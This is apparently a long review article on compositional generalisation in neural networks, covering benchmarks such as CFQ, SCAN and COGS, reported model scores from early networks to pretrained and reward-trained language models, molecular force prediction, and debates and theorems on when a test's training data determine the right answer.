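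The rule can also rank whole splits by the average easiness of their test examples. On COVR, this average, calculated from pairs of symbols, had a correlation of 0.79 with the models' accuracy. Compound divergence, calculated as for TMCD splits, had a correlation of only 0.36 in the expected direction. On the artificial version of Overnight, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.60. One likely reason for the gap is that compound divergence does not account for similarity between compounds.

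### Removing everything similar

Bogin and colleagues tested whether a new structure becomes harder when similar ones are removed from training. They chose a pair of symbols, a parent and its child, and held out every example that contained that pair or a sufficiently similar one. For comparison, they built splits that held out only about half of the similar pairs, leaving the others in training. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models.

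| Split | COVR | Overnight, artificial requests |
|---|---|---|
| Template split | 94.6% | 54.2% |
| About half of the similar pairs held out | 92.6% | 38.6% |
| All similar pairs held out | 19.7% | 8.4% |

On COVR, leaving half of the similar pairs in training brought accuracy almost back to its level on the template splits. This supports the idea that a new structure is hard mainly when training contains nothing like it.

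However, the averages of 19.7% and 8.4% come from only a few splits, and the accuracies varied widely. On COVR, the researchers discarded one split that their rule predicted would be too easy, which left four, and the standard deviation was 35 percentage points. On Overnight, they kept 11 of 44 splits. The experiment shows that the rule can find very hard splits, but not that every split without similar pairs is that hard.

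The same idea can help in choosing training data. When Bogin and colleagues had a limit on the number of training examples, they picked ones containing local structures not yet in the training set. On the three datasets they tried, accuracy was at least as high as with random selection at almost every training set size.

### What to report with a score

On COVR, a model might score about 95% or about 20% on a split where no test program occurs in training. A score on a compositional split therefore needs a statement of how new the combinations are. For images, this means stating the number of attributes, the value of c, the attributes involved, the proportion of combinations held out, and whether training contains every pair of values in a test image. For programs, it is useful to give the average easiness and the proportion of test examples that contain a structure with no close match in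 training.

Counting the combinations in a test set that also occur in training can show that almost none are new. In *From Sound to Sense* (2026), a model has to find objects in satellite and aerial images from spoken descriptions. The standard test set has 7,500 requests, which contain 278 different pairs of an attribute and an object type. All but one of these pairs, a brown "ground track field", also occur in training, so a model could do well by memorising pairs.

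The researchers built a new split by holding out whole pairs. They held out at most three pairs for any one attribute or object type, and left each with at least two partners. Since a model trained on the standard data has already seen the held-out pairs, they had to retrain it before using the new test.

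## What models have scored on new combinations

Keysers and colleagues tested three kinds of network on random and MCD splits of CFQ and SCAN: a recurrent network with attention, which can use any word of the question while it generates the query; a Transformer, the design behind today's language models; and a Universal Transformer, a variant that applies one layer repeatedly. They trained each network from scratch five times per split, on about 96,000 questions for CFQ, and averaged the results. They used the same settings for every split of both datasets. They replaced names with placeholders such as M0 so that the networks did not have to learn to copy them.

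| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

A general shortage of data can't explain the drop on CFQ, because on random splits all three networks stayed above 95% accuracy even with a tenth of the training questions.

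Keysers and colleagues also measured accuracy on splits with intermediate compound divergence, and it fell as divergence rose. A straight-line relation with divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy (R²), compared with 11% to 22% for the ratio of training length to test length. On SCAN, the networks' accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2, but on CFQ it did not.

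Accuracy can also differ widely between splits with nearly the same divergence. CFQ's three MCD splits all have a divergence of about 0.7, but the Transformer scored 34.9%, 8.2% and 10.6% on them. An average over the three hides how much higher the first score is.

The three networks tended to fail on the same questions. On the first MCD split, 68% of their errors were on questions that all three got wrong. Their wrong queries were about 20% too short, and the most common mistake was leaving out a clause.

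### More training data

In the original experiments, accuracy levelled off at about 80,000 training questions. Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ* (pronounced "star-CFQ"), checked this over a much wider range. They generated almost ten million questions with nearly the same rules as CFQ, then trained Transformers on sets of about 10,000 to nearly 900,000 questions. They kept the network size and the number of training steps fixed.

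On random splits, the error rate stopped falling between 100,000 and 300,000 training questions. At high compound divergence, it fell slowly at first, then faster, and was still falling at the largest training sizes, so more data kept helping with new combinations. Even with the most data, the error rate at a divergence of only 0.2 was about ten times that of a random split.

Tsarkov and colleagues suspect that the error rate on random splits flattened mainly because they held the amount of computation fixed. Their results therefore don't show what a larger network could do with the same data.

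A second experiment varied the rules and used random splits throughout. Adding 187 vocabulary rules and four syntax rules raised the error rate less than adding two vocabulary rules and 15 syntax rules, even though the extra vocabulary allowed far more new questions. The Transformer was evidently better at putting new words into known patterns than at handling more ways of building patterns.

### Pretraining

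All the networks so far learned only from the benchmark's own training data. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* tested T5 models of several sizes, which had first learned from a very large collection of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned these models (trained them further) on SCAN or CFQ. For comparison, they trained the smallest T5 from scratch.

| Model | Parameters | SCAN, jump | SCAN, length | SCAN, MCD | CFQ, MCD |
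|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, from scratch | 60 million | 1.4% | 19.4% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| T5-small | 60 million | 84.1% | 10.9% | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| T5-base | 220 million | 99.5% | 14.4% | 15.4% | 31.2% |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 98.3% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 40.9% |

Pretraining nearly solved the jump split, helped moderately on CFQ, and lowered scores on the length split. The researchers suggested that a pretrained model already represents "jump" much like "walk" and "run", so it can substitute one for another. That similarity would help little when the new combination is a larger structure.

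CGPS, a network designed for SCAN, processes the identity of words separately from the structure of the command. It scored 98.8% on the jump split, but 2.0% on SCAN's MCD splits and 7.1% on CFQ's, where the ordinary Transformer did better. A high score on the jump split was therefore a poor sign of broader ability.

Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, examined what kind of pretraining helps. He fine-tuned models pretrained on English, on 101 languages, on program code, and on only German-to-French translation. On COGS, all six models scored between 82.6% and 84.6%, compared with 32.3% for T5-base without pretraining. Pretraining on protein sequences made performance worse, so pretraining on a large dataset does not always help.

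Orhan doubted that pretraining helped mainly by letting models swap similar words, since the German-to-French model had seen no English. His results on the jump split support this less clearly. T5-base, pretrained mostly on English, scored 93.6% there, while models of similar size pretrained on many languages or on code scored 9.7% and 5.2%. The German-to-French model rose from 2.9% to 62.7%. Word similarity may well explain much of the gain on this split, but the gains on COGS need another explanation.

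The results on COGS are also very uniform. A model that passed all 18 lexical tests and failed the three structural ones would score 85.7%. Scores just below that would be consistent with a model that has learned to put familiar words in new roles but not to build new structures.

Orhan's experiments also show that results from networks trained from scratch can be misleading about the effect of size. Without pretraining, T5-base averaged 43.3% over seven SCAN splits, and a version with 3 billion parameters averaged 3.3%. With pretraining, they averaged 65.2% and 76.3%. The larger network probably overfitted these small datasets when it wasn't pretrained.

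### Changing the output

A CFQ question and its query can have quite different structures. "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" has one verb, but its query needs four clauses, one for each pairing of a director with a film. A model might parse the question correctly and still produce the wrong number of clauses.

In *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Pre-trained Models Using Intermediate Representations*, Herzig, Shaw and colleagues (2021) trained T5 to write a simpler notation first. For CFQ, the notation groups clauses with the same subject and relation, shortens the names of relations and adds brackets. A fixed program then converts the result into the full query. On the MCD splits, this method raised T5-base's score from 34.6% to 60.8%. Adding a second model, which corrected a draft with the help of a simplified outline, raised it to 67.8%. The best combination with the 3-billion-parameter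 T5 reached 83.9%, compared with 49.5% for the same model without the new notation.

An earlier attempt at grouping clauses had lifted T5-11B only from 40.9% to 42.1%, so the details of the notation matter a great deal.

On SCAN, Herzig and colleagues put brackets around the repeated parts of the action sequence. The sequence for "turn opposite left twice" became two bracketed groups of two LTURN actions each. T5-base had scored between 10.6% and 15.2% on the three MCD splits. With brackets, it scored 100% on two of them and 75.3% on the third. Its score on the length split rose from 14.5% to 54.7%.

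The brackets give the model some help, because the researchers used a grammar of the commands to place them in the training outputs. The model still had to produce the brackets itself in the test. These results show that much of the original failure came from the form of the answer, and that a model can recombine parts far better when the training outputs mark where each part begins and ends.

### Larger models

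By 2022, language models had grown to hundreds of billions of parameters, and larger ones were doing better on most tasks. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) tested whether larger models also did better on new combinations. They used T5 models of up to 11 billion parameters and PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion. The tests included COGS, CFQ, GeoQuery and a set of calendar requests.

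The answer depended on how they adapted the model to the task:

- With fine-tuning, larger models generally did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. CFQ was the exception.
- With examples in the prompt and no further training, larger models did better, but on most splits even the largest trailed a much smaller fine-tuned model.
- With prompt tuning, which trains a small set of added values and leaves the model itself unchanged, size helped more than with fine-tuning.

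In the calendar training data, many requests were about meetings, many were about who works with whom, and only a few combined the two. The request "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team" requires the model to look up the user's team and invite its members. T5-small wrote the correct code for this part, but T5-11B titled the meeting "Team Meeting" instead, which fits the pattern of an ordinary meeting request. Qiu and colleagues found that larger fine-tuned models made this kind of error more often, even though they made fewer syntax errors. The researchers did not see the same trend with the other two methods.

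### Breaking the question into parts

Least-to-most prompting has a language model solve the parts of a command first. The model reduces the SCAN command "look around right thrice and walk twice" to "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice", then translates these in order, using its earlier answers. In 2022, this method reached 99.7% on SCAN with 14 worked translations in the prompt.

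CFQ is harder to divide, because the translation of a phrase can depend on the rest of the question. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, adapted the method for Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code:

1. A series of prompts gets the model to find the clauses and phrases of the question.
2. A program picks between 4 and 35 examples that together cover as many of these parts as possible, from a pool of 1,000 training questions.
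3. The model answers a series of simpler questions, each a complete sentence, and finally the full one.

This brought the average on CFQ's MCD splits to 95.0% with about 1% of the training data. The table shows how scores had changed up to then.

| Method | First MCD split | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer from scratch | 34.9% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 17.9% |
| T5-base | 58.5% | 27.0% | 18.4% | 34.6% |
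| T5 with 3 billion parameters | 65.0% | 41.0% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| The same with a simpler notation | 88.4% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| LeAR, a specialised network | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Codex, solving parts first | 94.3% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.0% |

Decomposition accounts for only part of Codex's lead over T5. On 500 questions from the first MCD split, Codex scored 80.8% with plain examples in the prompt, although Drozdov and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and took the most common one. It scored 87.2% when it also wrote out intermediate steps, and 94.4% with decomposition and a single answer per question.

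The researchers also supplied some of the solution by writing prompts that show how to take a sentence apart and spending about an hour giving 52 database relations readable names. The new names probably don't explain the result, since T5-base scored within one or two points of its published accuracy with the same changes. The procedure for taking sentences apart matters more, so the 95% measures the model together with a method that people designed for the task.

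On COGS, the method scored 99.2%. A T5-base model trained on additional, automatically recombined examples had already reached 99.5%. By the end of 2022, researchers had methods that scored 95% or more on all three benchmarks. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* cautions that many of the specialised methods require additional training data or major changes to the network, and that nobody has shown these changes to work at scale beyond such benchmarks.

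Work on decomposition has since moved to longer and less artificial tasks. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, study the harness, the software around a model that determines what text it receives at each step. In their main example, the long input stays outside the model, which writes a program that cuts the input into pieces and passes each one to a new language model call. A task can then be far longer than any in training while each call still resembles those in training.

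Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the harness, its performance on the long versions closely followed its performance in training. Without the harness, the model often did better on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones. When a short program could solve the task, a simpler harness that only ran code also worked well. The fresh calls helped when each piece required a judgement about meaning. The study didn't use CFQ, SCAN or COGS, and it didn't control which atoms and compounds the model had already been exposed to.

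### Current scores and training with rewards

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* gives 2026 scores for two widely used open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and compares ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct output from the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes eight complete outputs for each training question, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. In the simplest version, an output earns a reward of 1 if it matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise.

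The rewarded models first went through a stage of ordinary fine-tuning, because training was unstable without it. All scores are averages over three runs.

| Split | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, rewarded | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, MCD | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
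| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| GeoQuery, template | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |

Rewards raised scores on every split, but mostly by one to four points. Another reward, which gave partial credit for using the right units and for arranging them in the right pattern, did about as well overall.

Rewards seem to help mainly by making the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. On CFQ's third MCD split, a fine-tuned model solved 77.9% of questions with one attempt each, and 83.3% when a question counted as solved if any of ten attempts was right. The model trained with rewards solved 81.6% with one attempt and 83.4% with ten.

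After fine-tuning, Llama got twice as many CFQ questions right as T5-11B had in 2020, with fewer parameters, so size can't explain the gain. A plausible cause is that newer models learn from much more text and code, but the study didn't test this. On COGS, both fine-tuned models are still at the level T5-base reached in 2021.

Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 date from 2024 and are far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. Their scores show how well models of this size do after ordinary fine-tuning, but can't be used to predict how the strongest models would score.

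### Forces between atoms

In chemistry, the units can be fragments of molecules. To simulate how a molecule moves, chemists need the force on each atom. Calculating these forces accurately is slow, so they train networks to predict them. Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, tested whether such networks can handle new molecules made of familiar fragments.

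The molecules are carbon chains, most with small groups of other atoms attached. An alcohol has an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom, and an aldehyde has an oxygen atom with a double bond to carbon. A carboxylic acid has both on the same carbon atom. The researchers took 1,000 snapshots of each training molecule in motion. They compared errors on new snapshots of the training molecules with errors on different molecules. In the last column, the second and third rows describe the network MACE, and the other rows describe the general pattern.

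| Training molecules | Test molecules | Force error on the test molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chains of 2–6 carbon atoms | Plain chains of 7–13 | Low for many networks |
| Alcohols and aldehydes | Carboxylic acids | More than 10 times as high |
| Molecules with one acid group | Molecules with two | Almost 10 times as high |
| Molecules with two acid groups or two amine groups | Molecules with one of each | Higher, but with a smaller gap |
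| Carboxylic acids | Alcohols and aldehydes | Typically about 10 times as high |

Errors in predicted energy grew even more. On molecules with a second acid group, MACE's energy error was about 1,000 times as high as it was on familiar molecules.

The force errors were mostly at the new combination. In one carboxylic acid that the researchers examined atom by atom, all six networks they compared predicted the forces on the carbon chain well but made errors at the acid group. The networks mostly got the direction of the force right but its strength wrong.

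Pretraining helped less than it had in language. Nourollah and colleagues also fine-tuned models pretrained on millions of molecules, and these did not consistently beat networks trained from scratch. Before fine-tuning, one pretrained model had errors of similar size on the training molecule and a new one. The researchers think its pretraining data included similar molecules, so neither was really new to it. Fine-tuning then reduced its errors on the training molecule but hardly changed them on the new one.

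The ratios depend on how low the error was to begin with, so a mediocre network can show a small gap. The fragments may also not be atoms in the strict sense, because the two parts of an acid group affect each other, and an oxygen atom there is in a physically different situation from one in an alcohol. The researchers acknowledge this problem for the test that goes from acids to alcohols and aldehydes, and it also applies in the other direction.

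### Which findings outlasted the small networks

Some of the lowest early scores came from small networks trained from scratch. The near-total failure on the jump split and the scores below 20% on CFQ's MCD splits both disappeared with pretraining. Training methods also partly explain the low scores on COGS. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) gives the original COGS scores as 96–99% on familiar combinations and 16–35% on new ones. But in Orhan's experiments, the small German-to-French architecture reached 62.7% on the new combinations even without pretraining.

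The relation between compound divergence and accuracy has lasted longer. Tsarkov and colleagues note that it also held for CGPS and for pretrained T5 models. It is hard to tell whether it holds for Codex, because scores of 94% to 96% on all three MCD splits leave little room for a trend.

Good performance on familiar data is still a poor predictor of performance on new combinations. The molecular networks with the lowest errors on familiar molecules were not always the best on new ones, and the language model without a harness often scored highest on the short tasks it had trained on.

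Progress has also been uneven across splits. On SCAN's "turn left" split, a Transformer trained from scratch scored 99.6% in 2020, while the fine-tuned models scored 69.0% and 78.1% in 2026.

Scores on SCAN's length split have changed least for models that simply learn to write the output. A recurrent network got 13.8% in the original SCAN experiments, T5-base got 14.4% in 2020, and Llama got 11.9% in 2026. Exact-match scoring makes the outputs look worse than they are. After training with partial-credit rewards, Llama's outputs had the right pattern at 92% of positions, but only 23% of the outputs were entirely correct. For molecules, by contrast, longer chains were the easiest of the five tests. The force on an atom depends largely on its neighbours, and an atom in the middle of a longer chain has the same kind of neighbours as in a shorter one.

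## Whether the training data determine the right answer

Suppose a model has to predict a number from the colour and shape of an object, and training supplies three of the four cases:

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 4 |
| Blue | 3 | ? |

Suppose the training data give a red circle the value 1, a blue circle 3 and a red square 4, and the test asks for the value of a blue square. If the effects of colour and shape add, changing red to blue adds 2, so the blue square is 6. If they multiply, the same change triples the value, so the blue square is 12. Both rules fit the training data exactly. If the reference answer is 6, a model that answers 12 scores zero, even though it has combined familiar units by one of these rules.

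More training data can narrow the choice of rules. If training also contains a green circle worth 2 and a green square worth 5, changing a circle to a square adds 3 for both red and green, but it multiplies the value by 4 for red and by 2.5 for green. This rules out the multiplying rule, but not a rule such as "add, but blue squares are worth 12", and no finite training set excludes every exception of this kind. A test of new combinations therefore always relies on some idea of which rules are reasonable, though tests differ in how much they rely on it. Kim and Linzen acknowledge this for COGS, writing that a model could fill the gaps in many systematic ways and that they expect the way that fits the principles of human language.

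### Two CFQ questions that every network failed

On the first MCD split of CFQ, all three original networks answered about 5,000 of the 12,000 test questions wrongly in every run. Keysers and colleagues picked some of these questions at random and searched the training data for their parts. One of the sampled questions was "What sibling of M0 was M1's parent?", where M0 and M1 stand for people.

| Part of the question | Occurrences in training |
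|---|---|
| "What" | 23,695 |
| "sibling of" with a name | 2,331 |
| A name with "'s parent" | 1,222 |
| "What [noun] was [noun phrase]?" | 416 |
| "What sibling" | 0 |
| "What [noun] was [noun phrase]'s [noun]?" | 0 |

Keysers and colleagues believe the training data contained enough information to answer this question. As evidence, they list similar training questions, such as "What costume designer did M1's parent employ?" and "What film director was a character influenced by M2?"

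In these examples "What" comes before a profession, which describes one person, whereas "sibling" relates two people. A model has to infer that "What" can also come before "sibling of M0". It has some grounds for this, because phrases of both kinds occur after "a", as in "a sibling of M0" and "a film editor". But questions that start with "What", a relational noun and "of", such as "What prequel of Goat Story 2", seem to be rare in training. In the random samples that Keysers and colleagues printed, four of the 20 test questions have this form and none of the 20 training questions do. If the form made up a fifth of the training data too, a random sample of 20 would contain none only about 1% of the time. If training never contained it, the data would also fit a rule that "What" goes only with words for kinds of people or things.

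The wrong answer itself points to a different problem. The correct query selects a person who has M0 as a sibling and M1 as a child. The wrong query, which Keysers and colleagues print, selects a person who has M0 as a sibling and also has another sibling, whose child is M1. In English, it reads "What sibling of M0 was a sibling of M1's parent?" The clause for "What sibling of M0" is right, even though that pair of words is new. The mistake is the extra person in the second half. It is hard to think of a rule that fits the training questions and requires this person, so the answer looks like a plain error.

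The test question "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" combines two conjunctions that appear only separately in training. Two rules would fit the training questions with a single conjunction. Under the first, each verb applies to each film, which gives four clauses about editing and directing. Under the second, the verbs and films pair off in order, as if the question ended in "respectively", which gives two. Another training question, about whether one person edited, directed and produced two films, counts against the second rule because three jobs can't pair off with two films. The network's query had three clauses, for editing M0, directing M0 and directing M1, which neither rule produces. This supports the claim by Keysers and colleagues that a compositional learner should be able to get this question right from the training data.

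Codex later succeeded on this split, but it had already been trained on a great deal of English text, so its success doesn't show what the CFQ training questions determine by themselves.

### Which COGS tests are fair

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues argued in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) that a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient for the generalisation it requires. They studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, and defined fairness using a very simple hypothetical learner.

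Moisio and colleagues describe this learner as a lookup table. It breaks each training example into steps and stores each step's input and result. A training set is fair if it fills every entry that the test examples need. A new word is allowed if its meaning has the same form as the meanings already seen in that place.

By this standard, the COGS test with "The baby liked the hedgehog" is fair, because "the hedgehog" has the same form of meaning as "the cake", and the training data contain many objects of that form. The test with "The cake on the table burned" is unfair, because the step that joins a subject to its verb has been applied only to simple subjects in training. Moisio and colleagues point out that the two nesting tests are unfair too. The correct outputs for those tests also contain variable names that never occur in the training data, so a network trained from scratch has had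 no chance to learn them.

Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) treated the lookup-table standard as a requirement that any fair task must meet. According to the account by Moisio and colleagues, they called the difference between lexical and structural tests fundamental and concluded that the test with "on the table" in the subject is not "well-posed". They supported this with three kinds of experiment:

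- They made a lexical test harder by removing similarities between the way the training data used the test word and the way they used other words of its class.
- They made the structural test easier by adding some of its test examples to the training data.
- They tested pretrained language models, which had met such subjects in ordinary text but had not seen the COGS test sentences. These models had no trouble.

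Moisio and colleagues reply that the experiments only show that this structural test is harder than the lexical ones. The second experiment is weak evidence, since almost any test gets easier when some of it is in the training data. Moisio and colleagues also find Geiger and colleagues' definition of fairness unclear, because it first treats the full lookup table as sufficient and then as a minimal requirement. A learner with every entry has enough information, but one with fewer entries may too.

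Their other argument is that people understand structures they have never met. Their example is a sentence whose subject is a clause of more than 30 words, which they expect readers to follow at once. But those readers have met many long English subjects, whereas a network trained only on COGS has never seen a subject described by a phrase like "on the table". The third experiment suggests that such experience matters a great deal. It may not guarantee success, though, since the COGS scores of Orhan's pretrained models are consistent with failure on all three structural tests.

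### Adding evidence without adding the answer

Adding related evidence that does not contain the test structure is a better way to find out what a training set leaves open. *ReCOGS* (2023) took this approach after examining when a compositional test is fair and when it implicitly contradicts its training data. COGS numbers its variables by the position of the word in the sentence. Because phrases like "on the table" never describe a subject in training, the training outputs almost never attach one to a low-numbered variable. A network can learn this pattern, which the test then requires it to break.

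To weaken the regularity, *ReCOGS* added filler words such as "um" to the training data and moved some objects to the front of the sentence, as in "The box in the tent Emma was sold". The score on the structural test rose from 0% to 20.5%. It then added sentences such as "A man painting the spaceship froze". Moisio and colleagues repeated this experiment and varied both the position of the "painting" phrases and the symbol that stands for them in the output.

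| "Painting" phrases in training | Their symbol in the output | Accuracy on "on the table" in subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% |
| In subjects only | Their own | 0.2% |
| In subjects and objects | Their own | 32.0% |
| In subjects only | The same as for "on the table" | 81.8% |
| In subjects and objects | The same as for "on the table" | 83.8% |

In the last two rows, "painting" behaves exactly like another preposition, so the training data already contain the structure in subjects. Only the combination of that structure with words like "on" is new, which makes the structural test a lexical one.

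The second and third rows are more informative because their training data don't contain the structure in any form. When the "painting" phrases appear only in subjects, the data fit a rule that subjects take one kind of phrase and objects take the other. When they appear in both subjects and objects, the data suggest that a phrase that can describe an object can also describe a subject. Moisio and colleagues think this is why accuracy rises to 32.0%. If word order and variable numbers were the explanation, the phrases in subjects alone should have helped just as much.

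More sentences of the original kinds do not provide this evidence. Moisio and colleagues added 60% more sentences with familiar structures and new words to the training data of their version of COGS, which has a slightly different output format, and accuracy went from 2.1% to 1.7%. The score of zero on the original test is therefore due in large part to training data that do not determine the right answer. Even the added evidence did not reliably lead networks to the intended answer. The 32.0% accuracy has a standard deviation of 17.6 points across runs, so networks with the same training data generalized quite differently.

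### What a kernel model can infer

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) proves which answers one class of learners, kernel models, can reach. These models convert each input into a fixed set of features and learn only how much weight to give each feature. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel models under certain conditions. The proof assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle.

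For a training input with the components z₁ and z₂, the output of such a model is a sum of three values:

f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The first two belong to the single components and the third to the pair. With the third value the model can memorise any training set. A pair that never occurred in training has no such value, which leaves

f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

With more than two components, the sum also includes a value for each smaller combination that occurred in training. In the table of colours and shapes, a kernel model that stored nothing about whole pairs would output 6 for the blue square. It has a built-in bias towards addition, and in general it can't learn to multiply on new pairs.

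The model can in principle solve addition. Suppose each input is a pair of symbols with hidden values between −4 and 4, and the correct output is their sum. Training contains every pair in which at least one symbol stands for 0, and the test pair is 3 and 2. The model could store 3 and 2 with the single symbols and answer 5. However, its learning method spreads each answer over all the features. With one choice of features that Lippl and Stachenfeld use as an example, two thirds of each answer goes to the single symbols and one third to the pair. For the training pair 3 and 0, the model stores 2 with the symbol for 3 and 1 with the pair. For 0 and 2, it stores 1.33 with the symbol for 2 and 0.67 with the pair. For the test pair, it answers 2 + 1.33 = 3.33 instead of 5.

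Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. Across a family of such tasks, the model's answer is the correct one multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S measures how strongly the features represent a single component, up to a maximum of ½, and p is the number of values that training shows in every pairing. In the example, S is 0.4 and p is 1, so m is 0.67. If training also contained every pair with −1 or 1, p would be 3, m would be 0.86, and the answer for 3 and 2 would be 4.29. An exact-match score would be zero in both cases, although the model has found the right kind of rule and applies it too weakly.

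Judging whether two items belong to the same group is a task that it cannot solve. Let the groups be A, B, C and D, E, F, and let the model output 1 for "same" and −1 for "different". Suppose training shows that A and C are the same, C and B are the same, D and F are the same, F and E are the same, and C and F are different. Anyone who knows that sameness carries over from one pair to the next can work out four new pairs:

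| | B | E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | 1 |

Because all four pairs are new, each output has to be a value for the first item plus a value for the second. Adding the outputs for A–B and D–E therefore uses the same four values as adding the outputs for A–E and D–B, so the two sums must be equal. But correct answers require the first sum to be 2 and the second to be −2, so no choice of values works, however long the model trains. The training data do determine the right answers here, given what "same" means, and the failure comes from the learner.

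### When the same data lead to opposite answers

In a third task, each input has a context and two features, and each feature belongs to category 1 or 2. The correct answer is the first feature's category in context 1 and the second feature's category in context 2. The hardest version holds out every input whose first feature is in category 2 and whose second is in category 1.

| First feature | Second feature | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | Used for |
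|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Training |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Training |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Training |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Test |

A model can ignore the features and always answer 1 in context 1 and 2 in context 2. This rule is right for two thirds of the training data, and the model can memorise the rest, but the rule is always wrong on the test data. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that kernel models trained on the same data each scored either 100% or 0%, depending on how strongly the model represented pairs of components compared with single components.

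Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary deep networks on versions of these tasks made from handwritten digits and small photographs. The networks' sums for new pairs were too small, as the theory predicts, but were more accurate when the training pairs were more varied. On the hardest context task, the networks scored worse than chance. The theory gives no numerical bounds for such networks, and they didn't test it on large language models.

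### A condition that guarantees the right answer

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* proves that a model that answers every training example correctly must also answer every test example correctly if three conditions hold. The model's steps must correspond to the steps of some correct procedure for the task, and each intermediate value must carry exactly the information that later steps need. Every input that a step of the procedure receives in the test must also have occurred at that step in training. This last condition is close to the lookup-table standard of Geiger and colleagues.

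The paper's example is the function

y = (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃,

where each x is 0 or 1, and ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. Training contains six of the eight possible inputs, and the test consists of 100 and 110. Each step in the test is familiar:

| Test input | First step | Seen in training in | Second step | Seen in training in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 | 101 | 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 | 010 |
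| 110 | 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 | 111 | 0 ⊕ 0 = 0 | 000 |

The training data alone don't determine the right answers. No training input has x₁ = 1 together with x₃ = 0, so a rule that always answers 0 in that case fits the training data as well as the correct rule does, but gives the wrong answer for the input 100.

A model with the right two steps can also fail if it keeps too much information between them. Suppose its first step outputs a when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, and b when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, although both should count as "different". The model can still fit all the training data. For the input 100, its second step receives b and 0. In training, b occurred only with a 1, in the input 101, so the model could give either answer. If the first step outputs only two values, its output for 100 is the same as for 010, so the model gives the correct answer.

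The proof that the conditions are sufficient assumes that all sets of inputs and values are finite, that each step is deterministic, and that the model handles familiar cases. The proof that they are also necessary further assumes that the model answers every training example correctly. It also assumes that if a model provably generalises, every input to every step in the test has occurred in training, "or an equivalent condition holds".

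The proof depends mostly on that last assumption, which lets it take the model's own computation as the correct procedure. The model then trivially matches that procedure. The necessity result therefore doesn't show that a network without these properties will fail, since such a network may give the right answers without a guarantee. The proof assistant Lean checked the whole argument, so the logic is sound, but the theorem describes a trained model and doesn't establish whether ordinary training will produce one like it.

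The theorem also helps explain why the dispute over COGS is hard to settle. In "The cake on the table burned", the step that joins the subject to the verb may receive a full description of the cake and the table, which would be a new kind of input. Or it may receive only a marker for the cake, which is the same input as in "The cake burned". The test is fair only to a model that computes in the second way.

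### Training on atoms alone

The training data do the least to determine the right answer when they contain only single units. *COGITAO* starts from the expectation that a model that has learned to rotate objects and to move them should be able to do both in a row. Its models receive an instruction with one symbol per transformation. If they trained only on single transformations, they would see only one-symbol instructions, which don't show whether to carry out two symbols from left to right or from right to left. The order can matter. For example, mirroring an L-shaped object and then turning it by 90 degrees gives a different result from turning it first and then mirroring it.

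*COGITAO* avoids this problem because all three of its tests of new sequences include some pairs of transformations in training. The researchers also made sure that each of the 28 transformations could be learned by itself. Their models, with about a million parameters each and 100,000 training examples per experiment, did well on familiar sequences but consistently failed on new ones. A lack of examples showing what a two-symbol instruction means can't explain these failures. Including some combinations in training may be necessary for success on new ones, but it is evidently not sufficient.

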